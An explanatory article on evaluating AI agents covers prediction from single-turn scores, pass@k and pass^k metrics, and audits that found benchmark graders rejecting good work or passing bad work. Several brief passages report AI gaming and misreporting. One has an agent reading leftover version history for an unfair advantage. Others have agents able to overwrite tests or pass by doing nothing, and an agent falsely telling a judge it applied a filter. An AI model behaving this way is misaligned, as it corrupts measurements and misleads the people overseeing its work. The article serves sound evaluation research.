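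Epoch AI found slight evidence that agentic skill is partly separate from general ability. The main component in its data captured about half the variation. A second component, of borderline significance, gave high weights to several agentic benchmarks and negative weights to some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Several Claude models ranked highest on this second component, which fits their developer's focus on agentic coding.

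The choice of models also affects how strong the relationship looks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main component in analyses like Ruan and colleagues' is largely a stand-in for model size.

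A simple model shows why the range matters. Let g be general ability, d whatever helps only on the single-turn test, and e whatever helps only in agent work:

$$x = g + d, \qquad y = g + e$$

Here x is the single-turn score and y the agent score. If g, d and e are independent, and d and e have the same variance, the correlation between the two scores is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

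Suppose a model's single-turn score and its agent score each combine a general ability, which affects both equally, with an independent test-specific part that has a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models from several years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a correlation of 0.94 between the two scores. Among the latest models, it might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, and the correlation drops to 0.50 on the same tests. Someone choosing an agent is usually comparing the latest models.

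### Where prediction fails

Kevin and colleagues compared static scores with live results for skills, the packages that agents load. They measured a skill's benefit by running the same agent on the same task with and without it. They also graded the skill's documentation without running anything, using about 50 fixed rules to check its structure and an LLM judge to rate qualities such as clarity and completeness.

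Neither grade predicted the benefit. Across 62 skills, the rank correlation between grade and benefit was −0.02 for the rules (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.23) and −0.03 for the judge (−0.27 to 0.22). These intervals rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The comparison is only indirect evidence about single-turn tests, because the static scores measure the quality of a document, not of a model's answers.

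The benefit of a skill is also harder to predict than an agent's overall score because it is the difference between the same model's scores with and without the skill. The model's general ability affects both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. In one comparison of models in the same harness, the benefit was smaller with a stronger model because the agent already did well without the skill.

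Anthropic's guide describes a second failure, at the code-review company Qodo. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its one-shot coding tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built tests that ran the model as an agent, which showed those gains much more clearly. This anecdote comes from the company that makes the model and includes no figures, but the explanation is plausible. If an older model already solves 95% of the short tasks, a new one can gain at most 5 percentage points on them, however much better it is at long ones.

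Predicting an agentic benchmark is also not the same as predicting how useful people will find the agent. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected ratings from people who used OpenHands for their own programming work. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Some of these comparisons rest on only a few dozen ratings. (The paper reports a correlation of −0.18 between the differences in benchmark scores and in ratings, but the seven pairs of figures in its table give about +0.30, so the count of disagreements is safer evidence.)

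### Different models and changes to one model

PACE compares different models, while Laskar and colleagues compared each model with a fine-tuned version of itself. The two studies therefore address different questions, although their results seem to conflict. In the study by Laskar and colleagues, fine-tuning greatly improved step scores but led to almost no completed workflows.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Four models each have an agent score exactly 30 points below their single-turn score. The developer of model B then trains it on thousands of questions like those in the single-turn test.

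| Model (all figures invented) | Single-turn score | Predicted agent score | Actual agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 85 | 55 | 55 |
| B after training | 75 | 45 | 26 |

The rule predicts that training will raise B's agent score by 20 points, but the score rises by 1. Over all five rows, the rank correlation between single-turn and agent scores is still 0.9, and the average prediction error is 3.8 points, the same as PACE's. A single-turn test can therefore compare models very well and still be useless for deciding whether the training worked.

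In the simple model above, a change in the single-turn score is the sum of the changes in g and d. Language models differ greatly in g because their developers used different amounts of data and computing power, and a higher g raises both the single-turn score and the agent score. Training on examples that resemble the test may mostly raise d, which does not improve the agent's performance.

The study by Laskar and colleagues fits this account fairly well. After fine-tuning, the four models ranked in the same order on judged steps as on completed workflows, apart from a tie at zero between the bottom two. The step scores therefore gave some indication of which model would do best, though they greatly exaggerated the gains from training.

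But the S-shaped curve is another possible explanation. An improvement that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 73% would raise a 1% rate to only 2.7%, a difference that a test with 77 workflows could easily miss. The small models may have improved, but not enough to finish a workflow. Testing models that already complete some of the workflows would help distinguish the two explanations.

Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to rank candidate models before full agent runs, which is close to what they tested. They also suggest using it to monitor a model during training, but their experiment doesn't test that because it includes only finished models, not successive versions from one training run. They acknowledge that a developer who knows the 100 items could train for them and raise the predicted score without improving the agent, and they suggest keeping the items private or changing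 them regularly. Even if the items are secret, training on similar questions could have the same effect. A developer can check for this by running the agent on a sample of real tasks before and after the training.

### Which tasks fail, how often, and with what harm

Even a perfect prediction of an agent's average score would leave out most of what a developer needs to know before using it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) points out that agents can fail different tasks in the same coding benchmark for different reasons, which one overall success rate does not capture. It tries to predict success on each task, building on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the simplest version, with θ for the agent's ability and b for the task's difficulty,

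$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

The method estimates a coding task's difficulty from the task's description, its tests, a reference solution and the state of the code. A model's scores on unrelated short questions contain none of this information. Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that developers can skip many benchmarks, but they note that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

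An average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed 75% of the time. One has a 75% chance on every task, while the other always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent tries every task three times, the first succeeds all three times on about 42% of the tasks and the second on 75%. A company could keep the second agent away from the tasks it can't do, but it would have to check the first agent's work on every task.

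The cost of a failure can vary even more. If f is the chance that an agent fails task i and h the harm when it does, the expected harm over N tasks is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i h_i$$

Suppose two support agents each fail 5 of 100 refund requests. One hands the customer over to a person each time, which costs the shop $4 per request, or $20 in total. The other sends $49.99 to the wrong customer each time, or about $250 in total. Both succeed 95% of the time, so a method that predicts success rates would give them the same score. Some harm also doesn't count as failure. In the skills study, even an exact prediction of the accuracy scores would not have revealed the leaked access key.

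## Tests that run the agent, and their own faults

A tester has to run an agent to find out which tasks it fails, how often and with what harm. Such a test no longer depends on three of the four conditions, because the agent reads the results of its own steps, a user can supply missing details along the way, and the tester can check what changed in the environment. But someone still has to decide in advance what a good result looks like, and the grader has to recognise one. Most of the faults in these tests come from this fourth condition.

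### How such a test is put together

In a test of the refund agent, the task is the customer's request and the criteria for success. The environment is a copy of the shop's database with the duplicate charge in it. The harness runs the agent, and one or more graders score the result. Each run is a trial, and the tester restores the database before starting the next one.

Every trial needs a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Leftover files can also lower scores, for example by filling the disk and making several trials fail together.

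The three types of grader are code, LLM judges and people. Code can compare databases, run a program's tests or search the reply for an amount. It is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a good result that comes in an unexpected form. An LLM judge can assess whether the agent explained the refund clearly. Anthropic advises testers to use a separate judge for each quality and to let it answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. People are the most trusted graders but the slowest, so testers mostly use them to check the other two.

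A tester can require every grader to pass the run or add up weighted scores. With weighted scores, an agent that finds the duplicate charge but fails to refund it scores higher than one that gives up at once. But weighted scores can also overstate how well an agent did. If the refund counts for half the points, an agent that is polite but never issues the refund can still score 50%.

Reference answers survive in these tests in other forms:

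| Fixed in advance | What the grader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | Compares the final database with it | τ-bench |
| Test suite | Runs it on the agent's code | SWE-bench Verified |
| Short final answer | Compares strings or numbers | GAIA |
| Rubric, a list of criteria | Checks each criterion, usually with an LLM judge | Research reports |

A test suite can have a similar fault to a reference answer, even though it looks the least like one. Each SWE-bench Verified task comes from a real bug report, and the agent has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards, while others already pass and should keep passing. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the suite can favour one particular solution, much as a reference summary reflects one writer's taste.

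### At least once, or every time

The same agent can succeed on one trial and fail on the next. Two metrics summarise repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k trials, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

For a success rate of 75% and three trials,

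$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}3 = 0.75^3 \approx 42\%$$

With ten trials, pass@k is above 99.99% and pass^k is below 6%.

Pass@k suits work where failed attempts do little harm and someone can pick out the successful one, such as writing a function that has good tests. For refunds, a shop would want to know pass^k instead, because pass@3 counts it as a success when an agent pays two wrong customers before the right one.

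Testers should compute both metrics for each task and then average each one across tasks. The gap between the two averages shows how inconsistent the agent is on individual tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, plots the two side by side.

An agent's true success rate is unknown, and cubing its observed rate overestimates, on average, the chance that three trials all succeed (pass^3). Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials. Of the 56 ways to choose three of those trials, 20 contain only successes, so a fairer estimate is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing 6/8 gives 42%.

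### When doing nothing passes

Repeating a trial makes a score more precise, but it can't correct a faulty grader. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two requirements for a sound test:

$$\text{the agent has the ability} \iff \text{it completes the task} \iff \text{the grader passes it}$$

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" defines two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task only when it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent completed the task. The paper derives the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these definitions and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

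τ-bench had the simplest failure. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35%.

That doesn't mean that every airline score is 38 points too high. An agent that looks up the booking and correctly refuses the change deserves its pass. The result shows that the grader can't distinguish this agent from one that did no work. Zhu and colleagues found errors in both directions elsewhere:

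| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A command in a log counts as a successful attack, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
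| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Irrelevant extra text and some empty replies pass | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

Running three artificial agents through a test would reveal several of these faults with little effort. One does nothing and another lists every possible answer; if either passes, the grader is too lenient. The third carries out a known correct solution, and if it fails, the grader is too strict or the task is broken. Similarly, when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic considers the task probably broken.

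### Good work marked as failure

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After corrections, and with a less constrained harness, the model scored 95%.

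The model was the same, so the first score badly understated what it could do. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the 53-point gain came from the corrections and how much from the new harness, and a change of harness alone can affect results considerably.

METR had a similar problem in its time-horizon tests. The instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions exactly, including Claude, did worse than models that ignored them.

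It can also be unclear what the right result is. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, and the benchmark marked the run as a failure. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the customer, but the airline might disagree. In the cancellation that *Soteria* describes, the benchmark passed a similar workaround and the researchers objected. A target state records one reading of the policy, and that reading will matter more often as agents get better at finding alternatives.

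### Rules, LLM judges and experts on the same runs

These examples show that graders can err, and *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do so for agents that use websites. Experts judged whether each of 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks had succeeded. A second expert reviewed one set of runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

The official graders were mostly rules that compare strings, page addresses or records. When the graders passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (precision). But the graders failed almost half the runs that the experts considered successful (55.9% recall). One question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so it rejected the agent's answer, which was a full sentence.

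LLM judges made the opposite mistake more often. None of the twelve reached a precision of 70%. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

These two figures determine how far a grader distorts the overall success rate. Let s be the true rate, R the recall and P the precision. A share sR of all runs are successes that the grader passes, and these make up a share P of everything it passes. The reported rate is therefore

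$$q = \frac{sR}{P}$$

Recall divided by precision (R/P) is 0.67 for the official rules, so the rate they produce is about two thirds of the true rate. For the GPT-4o judge, R/P is 1.19, so its rate is about a fifth too high. A grader with equal precision and recall would produce the correct rate even if many of its individual verdicts were wrong.

The distortion also differs between agents. These are the success rates on WebArena, in per cent:

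| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

Both automatic graders scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored it nine points below. The percentages are consistent with fewer than 80 tasks per model, so the small differences between the models in the graders' scores could be due to chance. But the experts also scored Claude 22 points above Qwen2.5-VL, and the rule-based grader reduced that gap to about one point.

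Judges often accepted the agent's statements as true. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but said it had, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges were even worse at detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed at most 7% of the time. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests a possible remedy, a judge that can use tools and inspect the environment.

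### What the audits of 2026 found

The judges in that study are old, but the rule-based graders are still in use. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0%). In 16 of the misjudged runs the agent had done the task, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken.

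The faults depended on the type of grader. WebArena's answer matching rejected good answers in 5 of 23 runs. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, 5 of 23 runs failed because of dead search engines or checks that block automated visitors. OSWorld included a task about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The researchers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, whose grader checks specific records in business software.

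An error rate of 15.3% can be consistent with rules that miss 44% of successes, because the two percentages have different bases. If 30% of all runs succeed, rules with the precision and recall above would pass 20% of runs and fail 80%, and about 17% of the runs they fail would be successes. The two studies also overlap, since 93 of the 150 runs come from AgentRewardBench.

The audit's own verdicts are uncertain. Two language models and two groups of people reviewed the 104 runs that were hardest or most useful to check, and their estimates of the share wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. GPT-5.5 found 14 wrongly failed runs when it had screenshots and 8 when it didn't. Dong and colleagues did not examine any passing runs, so their study can't show how often these benchmarks accept bad work.

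Tests in coding benchmarks can reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

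The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard, so it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. An agent that solved all the others without cheating would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A public test suite can therefore reject good work while also rewarding memorisation.

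OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation within months. In OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review assisted by AI agents marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, others were so weak that incomplete fixes passed, and some prompts were misleading or left out requirements.

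The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those percentage points must come from broken tasks. On those tasks, the models may have passed weak tests, guessed unstated requirements, or remembered the solutions, although OpenAI found less evidence of memorisation here than in SWE-bench Verified.

Careful work by experts reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), contributors and reviewers reread the agents' runs on research tasks and found that 9 of 168 had been wrongly marked as failures. The problem is smaller than in the other audits, but finding it required specialists who could follow the physics.

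### Letting a model write the grader

Careful graders take a lot of expert time to write, so researchers have asked models to write them. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had coding assistants write complete evaluations for 20 agents. Without guidance, the assistants often planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords. Some evaluations used the agent's own predictions as the correct answers, which guarantees the same score whatever the agent does. Giving the assistants instructions and code templates for evaluation raised the share of evaluations that ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt from 17.5% to 65%.

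*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that one model, GLM-5.2, wrote in several harnesses. The model saw the task and its starting environment but no solution. The study used kappa to measure agreement with the official graders and counted a missing verdict as an error. On τ²-bench, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across seven ordinary harnesses. It reached 0.79 with the Veritas harness, which lists the evidence the grader will receive and supplies relevant rules and advice on writing checks.

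On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, Veritas's graders passed only 45% of the reference solutions. Generated graders mostly rejected correct work there, whereas the official ones more often accepted wrong work. The official web graders had the opposite main fault, rejecting correct work. One likely reason is that a string match accepts only one exact form, while a test suite checks only the behaviour its writers thought of. The samples also differ, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately built wrong solutions to expose lenient graders, while Dong and colleagues looked only at failures.

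Models can help find faults in these tests. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares a task's materials with each other before any agent runs. An expert still has to confirm the faults it reports.

### Grading the path or the result

Graders sometimes reject good work because the agent didn't follow a prescribed method. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Even the simple refund plan discussed earlier had four valid orders. Grading the result avoids this problem and keeps the test usable when a new model works differently from the one the designers had in mind.

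The result is also harder to fake than the agent's account of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct their graders to judge a requirement by the state whenever the state is relevant, and to use the transcript only for what they can't check in the state. In one of their cases, a simpler grader counted an identity check as done because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database recorded no check.

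But a correct result can come from careless work. Zhou and colleagues argue for grading the agent's steps partly for this reason, and also because a failed run can include good error handling that deserves credit. The clearest examples of careless work are the near-misses in airline tasks, where an agent that cancels a booking without checking its date gets the right result only if the customer is telling the truth. Some requirements also apply to the steps themselves, such as asking the customer to confirm before a return.

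The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Dong and colleagues suggest that a grader should check exactly what the task states. For a refund, milestones like those in *ToolSandbox* could do this by requiring an identity check before the payment and allowing unrelated lookups in any order. Someone would have to write down the complete policy, but milestones would still handle most cases better than checking for a fixed sequence or checking only the final state.

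### How far practice has moved

Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models. The table compares papers from January to August of each year. A paper can have several of these features.

| Feature of the test | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests agents or tool use | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| The model interacts and receives feedback | 9.5% | 28.2% |
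| Scores by running code or checking the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Uses an LLM judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Compares with a reference or uses a fixed metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Uses direct human judgement | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Has a fixed set of tasks or starting states | 95.7% | 95.0% |

A larger share of new tests now involves interaction, but most still don't. Comparison with references has lost share, though the number of papers using it has risen from about 1,220 to about 3,420 because the whole field has grown. The fall in the use of human judgement is less reassuring, because the audits often relied on people to find the faults.

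The last row shows that a fixed task bank can be interactive. Of the 2026 papers with interaction, 89% also had a fixed set of tasks or starting states. Asuka-Bench, for example, has 50 fixed web-development tasks. In each one, the agent tries to build a site, receives feedback from a browser-based check and revises its code. Every agent gets the same tasks, which keeps the comparison fair, but the feedback depends on what the agent has built.

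A language model assigned these labels, and Wang checked whether the papers belonged in the collection but not whether the labels were accurate. The rises in interaction and in scoring by execution would still appear even if 5% of each year's labels were wrong. The study counts proposed tests, so it doesn't show which ones developers use.

The older and newer methods answer different questions, and a developer will usually need several of them:

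| Question | Suitable test | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model label ordinary reviews correctly? | Single-turn, exact match | Wrong or disputed labels |
| Is a summary accurate and complete? | Single-turn, with a check against the source and a judge for coverage | Agreement with people on similar documents |
| Can the model write a valid tool call? | Single-turn, call matching | Other calls that work equally well |
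| How often does the model make one particular mistake? | Single-turn, many attempts from the same recorded history | Whether that history is realistic |
| Which of many models should be tried first? | Single-turn items chosen to predict agent scores | Whether the models are similar or trained on such items |
| Can the agent finish the job without unwanted changes? | Full run, comparison of the environment before and after | Other correct outcomes, and an agent that does nothing |
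| Can the agent fix a bug? | Full run, test suite | Tests that are too strict or too weak |
| Does the agent follow the policy? | Full run, checks on required and forbidden events | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Can the agent succeed if it has several tries? | Repeated runs, pass@k | The cost of failed tries, and who picks the good one |
| Does the agent succeed every time? | Repeated runs, pass^k | A clean environment for each trial |
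| Do people find the agent useful? | Trials with real users | Enough ratings for each kind of task |
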